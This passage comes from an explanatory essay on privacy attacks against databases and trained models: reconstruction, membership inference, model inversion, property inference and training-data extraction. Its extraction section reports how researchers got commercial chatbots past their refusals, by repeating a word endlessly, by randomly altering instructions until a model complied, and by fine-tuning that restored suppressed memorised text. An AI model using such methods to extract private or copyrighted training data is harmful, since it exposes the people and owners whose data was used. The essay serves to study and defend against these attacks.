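Two mistakes in four is no better than guessing, but the bound is much stronger with more people. *In-class Exercises for Lecture 2 (Reconstruction Part 1)* (Smith, 2023) includes an exercise with 2,000 records and answers that may be off by up to 100 in either direction. The theorem limits the attacker to 400 mistakes, so she gets at least 80% of the secrets right. Random guessing would produce 1,000 mistakes on average.

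Coin-flipping is a fair baseline only if the secrets are evenly split. If only 137 of the 2,000 sailors have been treated, an attacker who guesses "not treated" for every sailor makes 137 mistakes without asking any questions. The theorem's guarantee of at most 400 mistakes would then not help the attacker unless the hospital's answers were more accurate.

Asking about every group is also impossible in practice, because 2,000 people form 2²⁰⁰⁰ groups, a number with 603 digits. Dinur and Nissim therefore devised a second attack, which *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains step by step. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions only has to grow in proportion to n. She lets each secret be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the search into a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve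 quickly. Then she rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. With high probability, she is wrong about at most a fixed multiple of E² people.

The faster attack needs more accurate answers. E must be well below √n, which is about 45 for 2,000 people. But Cohen and colleagues note that the attacker can still reconstruct the data efficiently if three-quarters of the answers have small errors, even if the rest are wildly wrong.

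An attacker can also use the method to find out which records are in a dataset. Suppose a rival navy has a commercial satellite company's full catalogue and wants to know which pictures the ministry bought. It treats each picture as an unknown value, 1 if bought and 0 if not, and the same mathematics applies. Machine-learning researchers call this membership inference, and *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* calls it a "tracing attack".

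One defence is to limit the number of queries the owner answers. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, summarise the 2003 result as showing that the noise must be large enough to make the database almost useless, unless the number of queries grows more slowly than the database. They thought such a limit was becoming realistic as databases got bigger. For example, ten thousand queries about two million records is one query for every 200 records. But the owner must count everyone's queries together, because users can share their answers.

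The data owner can also make the answers less accurate, but doing this carelessly may stop one attack and leave the data exposed to another. Cohen and colleagues imagine an owner who throws away a random half of the records and answers from the other half, scaling up the counts. Nobody can reconstruct 75% of the secrets from those answers, because half of them are gone, but the people whose records he kept may have no protection.

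Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial product that tried to block reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before to a commercial system built specifically to protect the people in its data.

### The 2010 census

The largest test involved the population of the United States. Every ten years the Census Bureau asks each household how many people live there and what their ages, races and ethnicities are. The law requires households to answer truthfully and the Bureau to keep the answers secret for 72 years, according to the blog post *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*. But the Bureau also publishes tables that count residents by age, sex and race for areas as small as a single city block.

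Tables can be turned back into individual records. Suppose one table for a small block lists two females and one male, another lists one child and two adults, and a third lists no male children. The residents must be a girl, a woman and a man, although no table describes any of them individually. These records have no names, so an attacker who wants to identify the residents must match the records against another list, such as a marketing database with names and addresses.

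In 2018 the Bureau ran this attack on a far larger scale, using its own tables from the 2010 census, and compared the reconstructed records with the confidential originals. It judged that they matched closely enough to be a threat, and adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance explains much of the agreement. A block with 200 residents has people of most ages, so an invented 34-year-old woman will often match a real one. To interpret a match rate, we need to know how many matches invented records would produce. The same problem arises with the naval hospital, where a list marking everyone as "not treated" would be mostly right but reveal nothing.

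Researchers at the Bureau replied that chance could not explain the blocks where only one set of records fits the tables. They also pointed to residents whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. A guess based on the neighbourhood would usually be wrong about these people, but the reconstruction was usually right.

Both sides may be correct, because they measure different things. Chance can explain a large share of the matches across the whole country even if reconstruction exposes the residents who stand out. That exposure matters more for privacy, because an outsider could not already guess those residents' details. The overall match rate is therefore not necessarily a good measure of the harm.

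### Why the theorem does not settle the question for trained models

The proof needs both accurate counts and a free choice of which groups to count, and a classifier offers neither. The hospital and the Census Bureau published counts of their own records, but when the ship recogniser answers "frigate 71%", the 71 is not a count of anything in the ministry's files. There is therefore no true count to compare it with and no E to put into the theorem. An attacker also can't choose 500 of the training images and ask about those alone. She can only send a picture and see how the whole model responds to it.

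Some records also affect a trained model more than others. Removing any one sailor from a count changes the total by at most one, but the only picture of a new submarine may leave a much clearer trace in a model than one frigate picture among thousands. Kegelmeyer's slides quote earlier research which found that outliers, the records least like the rest, are the most vulnerable to privacy attacks. The average risk across all two million images could therefore look low even if the submarine picture was badly exposed. An intelligence service is likely to care most about such pictures, because unusual subjects are often the ones an adversary is trying to hide.

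An attacker who can add records to the training data may be able to make the model leak more information. Kegelmeyer describes an attack that adds correctly labelled examples unlike the target, which makes the target more of an outlier. A check for false labels would not catch this attack, because every label is true.

Some of the differences favour the attacker. A count over a large group usually reveals one person's secret only when combined with other counts, but a model that writes text can sometimes reveal a whole secret in one answer, as in Song's example of the credit card numbers. The theorem does not prove that a model leaks, and because of this difference it does not set an upper limit on what a model leaks either.

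It does apply directly to any part of the ministry's system that calculates statistics from the stored records. Suppose an allied officer asks how many images the ministry took of a certain port in May, and the software counts the files and replies. He is in the same position as the researcher at the naval hospital, even if the model has memorized nothing. An agency that keeps its secrets out of training and supplies them by retrieval could accidentally create this exposure if it lets users ask for totals over documents they aren't allowed to read.

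## Whether queries reveal who or what was in the data

The Dinur–Nissim theorem does not cover trained models, so researchers have had to run experiments to measure how much these models leak. They train a model on records they chose, attack it as an outsider would, and check their conclusions against the list of records. Most of these experiments test membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model's owner trained on it.

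### Testing a model for a single record

A model usually performs better on its training examples than on new ones. The ship recogniser might identify a frigate with 99% confidence in a training picture and 85% in a new picture of the same ship. But an attacker who sees 99% can't conclude much about whether the picture was in the training data, because it may just be easy to recognise. She needs to know what a similar model would output for that picture if it had been trained on it, and if it hadn't.

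Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, made this comparison possible by training stand-ins called shadow models. The attacker collects records like those she thinks the owner used. She trains each shadow model on some of them and holds back the rest, so she knows which records each model was trained on. She then queries the shadow models with both groups, labels each output "in" or "out", and trains another classifier on these labelled outputs to tell the groups apart. Finally, she queries the owner's model with the record she cares about and passes the output to her classifier, which labels it "in" or "out".

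"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested whether an attacker could query a model to tell if a record was in its training data. The models were built by Google and Amazon for customers, without revealing how. They were trained on 10,000 shoppers' records, each showing which of 600 products the shopper had bought, and they sorted shoppers into 100 shopping styles. Half the test records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attack identified a record as training data, it was right a median of 94% of the time across the 100 styles for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's.

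Google's model had overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training shoppers (99.9% sorted correctly) than on others (66%). When the task had just two shopping styles, a Google model sorted 98% of new shoppers correctly, and the attack did no better than guessing. Overfitting isn't the only factor in leakage, though, because one Amazon model overfitted more than Google's and leaked less.

If the ministry returned a ship class without a score, the attack might become less accurate but still work. On a shopping model that Shokri and colleagues trained themselves, removing the scores cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. Some leakage remained because the model's mistakes followed a different pattern for members and non-members. A standard technique against overfitting cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and also made the model better at sorting new shoppers.

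To run the attack, an adversary needs records resembling the secret ones and a way to train similar models. Shokri and colleagues partly avoided the first requirement by starting with a random shopping record and changing it until the target model classified it confidently, which took about 156 queries per record. Similar models trained on these synthetic records still gave an attack that was right about 90% of the time. But they warned that the method may fail on high-resolution images, so keeping a dataset of satellite pictures secret still offers some protection against a rival without comparable ones.

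Membership inference also requires the attacker to have the record itself. A rival can test whether the ministry trained on a certain photograph of a dry dock only if it has that photograph, perhaps because it bought or stole a copy. The test can't show the rival a picture that only the ministry's satellite took.

### How to judge a membership test

An attack can have decent average accuracy and still be unreliable at identifying members of the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with a simple attack that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. It did well only at the high-loss end, where the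 top 1% of pictures were all non-members.

Carlini and colleagues also imagined two attackers. One identifies 0.1% of the people in a dataset with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first attacker learns anything she could act on. The researchers therefore recommend fixing a low false positive rate (the share of non-members the attack wrongly flags) and then measuring the true positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags). False positives also mislead an attacker who uses a membership test to check whether text she extracted from a model is genuine training data.

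Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, takes into account how hard each record is. Suppose the rival navy bought a picture of a dry dock and wants to know whether the ministry trained on it too. The rival trains 256 ship recognisers on its own pictures, including the dry dock in half of them. With the picture, its models typically give the right class a confidence of 95%; without it, they give 62%. The rival converts each confidence p to a scale on which the results form roughly a bell curve,

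φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and calculates the mean and spread of each group. Then it queries the ministry's model, which returns 93%. The rival divides the height of the first bell curve at that value by the height of the second:

Λ = p(φ | picture in the training data) / p(φ | picture not in the training data)

If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, Λ is about 8, so the ministry's answer is about eight times as likely if it trained on the picture as if it didn't. For an easy picture that gets 99% from both groups, Λ would be close to 1 and the rival would learn almost nothing.

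At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Shokri and colleagues' attack detected 0.3% and 1.6% under the same conditions. LiRA detected only 1.4% on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. It worked about as well when the attacker's training data did not overlap with the owner's. Training the stand-ins takes the most computation. Each one took six minutes for CIFAR models, but the computation would be enormous for a large language model.

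Hiding the weights does little to prevent membership inference, though it makes a model considerably harder to fool. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that black-box membership tests are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the model's loss on a record is the strongest single clue. An attacker who sees the score for the correct class can calculate that loss. The same paper reports that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on new examples to its loss on training examples. The ministry could monitor this ratio without running an attack, although an average may hide a few badly exposed pictures.

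### A million candidates

Even a test with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the rival has a catalogue of 1,000,000 commercial pictures and the ministry trained on 1,000 of them. The rival's test detects 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 10 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 pictures. Only 10 of the 1,009 flagged pictures, about 1%, came from the ministry's data, and the rival can't tell them apart from the false alarms.

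If members and non-members had been equally common, the same test would have been right about 91% of its flags. The difference comes from how rare members are in the catalogue. In general,

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the test multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999. The table applies the same calculation to Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, assuming that a ship recogniser would leak as much as the CIFAR-10 models did.

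| Members detected | False positive rate | True hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the example above) | 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| 8.4% (LiRA) | 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| 2.2% (LiRA, stricter threshold) | 0.001% | 22 | 10 | 69% |

With the stricter threshold, the rival finds fewer members, but most of the pictures it flags are members. Even 22 pictures out of 1,000 could be enough to show which harbour the ministry has been buying pictures of.

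A rival with good reason to suspect that a particular picture was in the training data needs a much weaker test. If the rival initially puts the chance at 50%, a flag from the test in the first row raises it to 91%. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the picture was not in the data, because that test misses 99% of members.

### The dispute over language models

Membership tests seemed at first to work on large language models too. But researchers often took members from documents published before a model's training cutoff and non-members from documents published afterwards. The two groups differed in date as well as membership, so an attack could separate them by topic or vocabulary.

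Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the choice of non-members affects an attack's score. They attacked Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data are public. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. With Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as non-members, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.796. The same attack scored 0.579 when the non-members came from the same period as the members. Das and colleagues, whose study is recounted in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), beat the reported attacks on several published benchmarks with classifiers that had no access to the model.

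Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Nearly every AUC was below 0.6, with computer code as the main exception. They suggested that a single document leaves little trace because the training data are huge and the model usually trains on them only about once.

Their other explanation was that text repeats itself. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in their non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, so it is unclear whether an attacker should count such an article as new. Conversely, when the researchers replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) in a training document, the attacks confidently classified the result as a non-member, although nearly all of its information had been in the data. Exact membership is therefore a poor measure for a military secret, because an adversary who wants to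 know whether the ministry has learned that a frigate sails on Thursday doesn't care how the report phrased it.

These results could mean either that language models leak little or that the attacks were weak, since none of them used a set of models trained to stand in for the target. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text. They used 128 stand-in models for each LiRA attack. When the target models went through their data once, as is usual, this stronger attack found a signal, but not a large one. The AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

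The most confident individual predictions were not very reliable either. When Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 documents that the attack on one model ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability, which suggests that detecting a document and recovering its text are separate problems.

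Repetition made the attack stronger, with an AUC of 0.797 against a model trained on its data ten times. This matters for the ministry because an owner with only ten thousand reports may train on them several times during fine-tuning. The low figures for models trained once on a large part of the web are therefore weak evidence that a small secret collection is safe.

### One document and a whole collection

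In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues published a more direct measurement. They repeated one stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the model's data and training recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly inserted one document from each pair into the training data. The institute's own model was an almost ideal stand-in because it was trained on the same data in the same order, except where the researchers had inserted documents.

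No real attacker would have such a good stand-in. Even with it, the main test had an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had trained on once, and detected only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined version detected 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of source. Attacks without a stand-in performed close to chance. Detection improved greatly with repetition, and the test detected most members once they had appeared between four and eight times.

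The weak signals can also be combined to detect whether a collection of documents was in the training data. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test required 14 pairs with a stand-in that an attacker could train by following the published recipe, and 87 with only the published version of the model from before this training stage.

If a ministry fine-tunes an openly released language model on intelligence reports, a rival that queries the model might discover one of the ministry's agents, even if it learns nothing new about its own documents. Suppose a rival navy suspects that one of its officers is passing documents to the ministry. The navy has those documents, can find or write similar ones that the officer never handled, and can download the model that the ministry started from. It could then check whether fine-tuning raised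 the probability of the officer's documents more than that of the others. On these figures, about 87 pairs might be enough, and fewer if the ministry trained on each document several times.

The test needs the model's exact probability for each token, which the ministry could withhold. The figures also come from a single model with 1 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to a larger one. But further training might not help the ministry. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through the institute's full programme for turning it into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The signal faded more during the original training, where documents inserted in roughly the first sixth kept at most 21% of their peak signal by the end.

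### Filling in a hidden attribute

In a model inversion attack, the attacker knows some facts about a person or object and uses the model to infer another. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced the attack in *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*, using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so they asked whether someone with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

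An attacker can use a model that recommends drug doses to infer which version of a gene a patient has. Suppose she knows the patient's age and weight, and that the patient takes 21 milligrams a week. She enters the age and weight once with each possible version of the gene. If the model recommends 35 milligrams for version A and 20 for version B, the patient probably has version B. She should also consider how common each version is, because a rare version needs a closer match to be the more likely explanation.

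In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to models that return confidence scores. Kegelmeyer's face-recognition example works this way. The attacker needs only a name and fairly precise scores.

Shokri and colleagues objected that inversion may reveal nothing specific to the training data. The link between a gene and a warfarin dose holds for patients in general, so the attack also works on people whose records the model never trained on. The attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. An owner can't prevent this kind of inference without making the model useless, because it follows from the pattern the model is supposed to learn.

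They also pointed out that inverting a face recogniser gives a recognisable face only because all the pictures in each class show the same person. The classes in CIFAR-10 are broader, and the ship class, for example, contains pictures of many different ships. When they inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, none of the ten results showed a recognisable object. At best, a result vaguely resembled an average of all the pictures in its class.

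Inverting the ministry's "frigate" class would probably produce a similar blur. A class with only one vessel, such as a navy's sole aircraft carrier, is closer to the face example. The rival already knows what its own carrier looks like, but the reconstruction might show which features the ministry's model relies on, and therefore which ones the rival should disguise.

The objection about general patterns is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for a hospital. A link between a gene and a dose is ordinary medical knowledge. But suppose the ministry's analysts have discovered that boats with a certain radar mast carry a new missile, and they label their pictures accordingly. A rival could learn of this link by querying the model with pictures of boats with and without the mast, even without recovering any training picture.

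### Finding out what the collection covers

Property inference means learning facts about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on logs from Bitcoin computers, which could reveal whether those machines were patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. An attacker would find that useful even if she never learned what any single log contained.

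Ateniese and colleagues introduced the attack on older kinds of model. According to Shokri and colleagues, Ateniese's team used a model's parameters to infer general facts about its training data, such as whether it included records of people of a particular race. This requires white-box access. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that later researchers extended such attacks to neural networks and to models that generate images.

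Attackers can estimate some properties of a fine-tuned language model's data from its outputs. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) presents two methods. In the simpler one, the attacker has the model generate many texts and counts how often the property appears. For a model fine-tuned on conversations with patients, she could generate similar conversations and count how many of the patients are women. In the other, she trains shadow models on datasets with different known proportions of women and records how often certain words appear in their outputs. She then trains another model to predict the proportion from the word frequencies, and applies it to the target model's outputs.

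A rival navy could adapt the second method to find out whether the ministry watches a certain port. It would train stand-in recognisers, some with many pictures of the port and others with none, send them all the same test pictures, and look for outputs that differ between the two groups. Then it would send those pictures to the ministry's model. It could investigate resolution the same way, using stand-ins trained on sharper and blurrier images.

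For property inference, the rival needs a specific property to test for and enough suitable pictures to build training sets with and without that property. It does not need any pictures from the ministry's collection. This attack fits the ministry's situation better than membership inference does, because the rival can photograph its own ports and wants to know whether the collection has the property.

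The experiment by Banaei and colleagues suggests that queries can reveal the kind of material in a model's training data more readily than whether it included a particular document. Inserting some scientific papers into the training data made the model assign higher probability to other papers from the same source that were not inserted. The log-probability of each token in those other papers rose by 0.042 on average, while inserting a paper itself added only 0.023. A ship recogniser is a different kind of model, but heavy training on pictures of one harbour might likewise improve its scores on new pictures of that harbour.

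A high score would not prove that a port was in the training data, because the ministry's model might do well on a port that resembles one it trained on, or on one that is usually sunny and has ships that are easy to tell apart. The rival would need varied stand-ins to rule out these explanations, and the more ports it asked about, the more false alarms it would get.

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* proposes alignment, meaning further training that shapes a model's responses, as a defence for language models. This may not also hide individual documents, since much of the membership signal survived later training in OLMo. For its ship recogniser, the ministry could add pictures of ports it has no interest in to the training data, so that good performance on a port would no longer show that the ministry was watching that port. It would have to obtain and label enough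 of these pictures to make the decoys convincing.

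## Whether queries recover the training text itself

Training data extraction could give an adversary documents she has never seen, whereas a membership test requires her to have the document already. Hayes and colleagues found that a model can be vulnerable to membership tests without reproducing the documents those tests detect.

When given an image, the ship recogniser returns only a class and a score, which cannot contain a training picture. But its written answers could contain passages from the ministry's ten thousand reports. Whether a rival can extract the reports depends on how much of them the model memorized and whether the rival can find and recognise the memorized parts.

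### Why models memorize

A language model learns by predicting a document one token at a time, and each training step raises the probability of the token that came next. The model can often predict that token from a general pattern. For example, a model trained on thousands of naval reports will give "port" a high probability after "the frigate returned to" without storing any particular report. But no general pattern predicts the digits after "the source's telephone number is", so training can raise their probability only by storing the number in the model.

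Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a model is more likely to complete a training passage word for word if the training data contain more copies of it, the model has more weights, or the prompt includes more of the passage. A longer prompt helps because it matches fewer passages. Hundreds of reports may begin with "At first light", but a forty-word opening probably matches only one. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the sampled passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. The researchers deliberately sampled many repeated passages, so these percentages are too high for ordinary documents.

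Large models also memorize passages that occur only once. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave several related models the first 50 tokens of such passages and asked for the next 50. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, reproduced 20% of the continuations exactly, and the largest, with 6 billion, reproduced 71%. The benchmark's designers had picked fairly easy passages, so the rise with model size is more informative than the percentages.

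In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman gave a reason to expect even a well-trained model to memorize some of its training data. Real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of thing appear thousands of times and many appear only once or twice. Suppose the ministry has one picture each of 500 rare vessels. Some of the pictures are mislabeled and useless for training, while others are the only examples of a type of ship that will appear again next year. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the useful pictures from the mislabeled ones, so a training procedure does best on future pictures by fitting all 500. If rare types make up a tenth of next year's sightings, a model that ignored every one-off example could get up to a tenth of all sightings wrong.

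His theorem concerns labels, such as the class of a ship, and does not show that a useful model must be able to reproduce its training records. Learning a telephone number from one report does not make the model more accurate on other reports. But training keeps adjusting the weights to predict the number better, as it does with any text the model has failed to predict.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how strongly a model has memorized one secret in *The Secret Sharer*, the research behind Dawn Song's example of credit card numbers in emails. Suppose a report contains a nine-digit number. The tester takes the words that come before it, has the model calculate a probability for every possible nine-digit number in that position, and sorts the numbers from most to least likely. The secret's place in the list is its rank, and

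exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ 1,000,000,000 is about 29.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure | Guesses needed, starting from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 500 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A high exposure is good evidence of memorization, because a model that never trained on the number would put it at a random place in the list. It would reach an exposure of 10 only about once in a thousand times and an exposure of 20 about once in a million.

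Exposure is mainly useful to the owner, because finding a number's rank requires knowing the number. The ministry could generate random numbers, plant them in its reports before training, and measure their exposure afterwards. The result would show how well the model retains a number that appears once, or five times, without putting a real secret at risk.

A secret can have a high exposure even if the model rarely outputs it. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues trained a small language model on text that included a made-up social security number. Given the words before it, the ordinarily trained model produced the right nine digits with a probability of about 0.002, so an attacker who asked once would almost certainly have got a wrong answer. But because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most 500 numbers can have a probability that high. The true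 number therefore ranked in the top 500 of a billion, an exposure of at least 20.9.

### What repeated queries add

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If one query yields a memorized passage with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

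1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query has a 1% chance of returning a training passage, an attacker has a 63% chance of seeing it after 100 tries and a 95% chance after 300. At Al Mamun and colleagues' figure of 0.2%, the attacker needs about 350 tries for a 50% chance. An insider with ten thousand queries has a 63% chance of seeing a passage that comes up once in ten thousand answers, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that comes up once in a million. A red team that asks each question only once can easily miss text that an attacker would find by repeating the questions.

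Longer passages are much harder to extract in one answer, because the model has to produce every token correctly. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce 50 tokens in a row 61% of the time, but 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Attackers get around this by asking for a short piece, feeding it back and asking for the next piece.

The owner can make the model always choose the most likely token. Repeating a question then gives the same answer, so the attacker has to vary her wording. The formula also assumes that she will recognise the right answer. At p = 1%, about one answer in a hundred contains the memorized passage, and the other 99 may look just as plausible.

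### From GPT-2 to whole books

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 pieces of text, some from an empty prompt and some from snippets of other web pages, and used membership tests to pick out 1,800 that looked memorized. OpenAI checked these against its training data and confirmed that 604 were memorized. Some of those contained people's names, telephone numbers and addresses.

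GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Companies later trained their models to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, which made this kind of attack much less effective. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around that training by having ChatGPT repeat a single word endlessly. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes output training text instead. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text from the web.

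In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books so thoroughly that the researchers could recover almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening. They had the model's weights (white-box access), so they could use a search method that compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable.

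Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same thing on four commercial models through their ordinary query interfaces in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two models complied. The other two refused, so the researchers randomly changed letters or shuffled words in the instruction until each model complied. The results of the best run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on each model are below.

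| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, so chance can't explain the matches. The table shows what was possible with each model, but because the settings differed, it can't be used to rank how well companies protect their data. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, but most runs on books still under copyright recovered 10% or less.

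An attacker who is allowed to fine-tune a model can also use fine-tuning to extract text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial models to turn model-written summaries of 300- to 500-word excerpts from Haruki Murakami's novels back into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors and collected 100 answers to each. The models reproduced long passages from those books, in one case more than 460 consecutive words, although neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts contained the text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words.

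The study's best-known figure is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this counts every word in a matching run of five words or more, in any of the answers. For books by other authors the average was 49%, and about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Some runs that short are common phrases, though the researchers checked how much would match by chance and found that it was well below their results. *Coraline* is much stronger evidence, because GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the book in runs of more than 50 words.

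Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are almost certainly in the models' original training data, and this worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which probably aren't in that data, the models released almost no long passages. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have restored access to text that the models had already memorized.

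Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct test because Meta released versions from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure. The assistant version reproduced between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised the figure to between 50% and 80%. Teaching the model not to quote its training data had hidden the text without removing it. So if the ministry's model never quotes a report during testing, that is weak evidence about what a thief could extract from stolen weights.

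### Starting without the text

Researchers who study extraction usually have the text they are trying to extract. Ahmed and colleagues began with a book's real opening, and Liu and colleagues made their summaries from the books themselves. They used the text to decide what to ask for and to check the answers. A rival seeking the ministry's reports would have neither advantage, and the first question is whether she could steer the model towards a report she has never read.

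Extraction seems to depend heavily on how closely the prompt matches the original text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted models with the 200 tokens that preceded email addresses, telephone numbers or Twitter handles on English web pages. Many of the leaks persisted when the researchers translated the prompts faithfully into Italian, Spanish, French or German. But leaks dropped sharply when the prompts lost the original wording, even if they stayed in English. An attacker who knows only roughly what a document says would therefore likely extract less.

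Liu and colleagues' summaries also changed the books' wording, but their models still produced the original text. In GPT-4o, 40% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so a loosely related cue could be enough. However, those models had been fine-tuned for the task, and the books were famous. Books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.70. Popular books appear on the internet in many copies and quotations, while an intelligence report may exist in only one copy.

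An attacker who knows the format of a record can partly make up for not knowing its wording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked bots that book restaurants or travel. These bots turn each conversation into a short summary made up of fields, such as the restaurant's name, the time, the number of guests and a telephone number. The researchers had no access to the original conversations, so they simulated conversations with the bot to work out which fields it used. They then prompted it with only the marker that comes before a summary, and restricted its output to valid fields.

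At best, 67% of the single values and 26% of the complete summaries that their method ranked highest came from the training data. When they supplied part of a real summary, the best results rose to 100% for single values and more than 70% for complete summaries. A single value may reveal very little, since any restaurant bot's records will include Italian food, but a complete summary could reveal where someone planned to be on a certain evening. Intelligence reports often follow templates too, with fixed headings for the date, place and source, so a rival who knows the template would already have part of the text.

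Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, gave the attacker even less help. They fine-tuned models on 5,040 questions and answers, mostly in mathematics, and assumed that the attacker knew only the subject. The attacker listed about 400 topics, asked the model for questions about each, and collected around 40,000 responses. The responses from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, included near-verbatim copies of about 120 questions, or 2.4% of a mathematics training set. Before fine-tuning, the same model's responses had matched only 0.04%, so it had learned nearly all of the copied questions from the secret set.

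A leak of 2.4% would be about 240 of the ministry's ten thousand reports. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because a maths problem is a sentence or two long and a report runs to several pages. But an attacker can apparently recover some records from a small private collection using only a list of likely subjects, and a rival navy could write a good list of what a ministry watching it would care about.

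### Telling a secret from an invention

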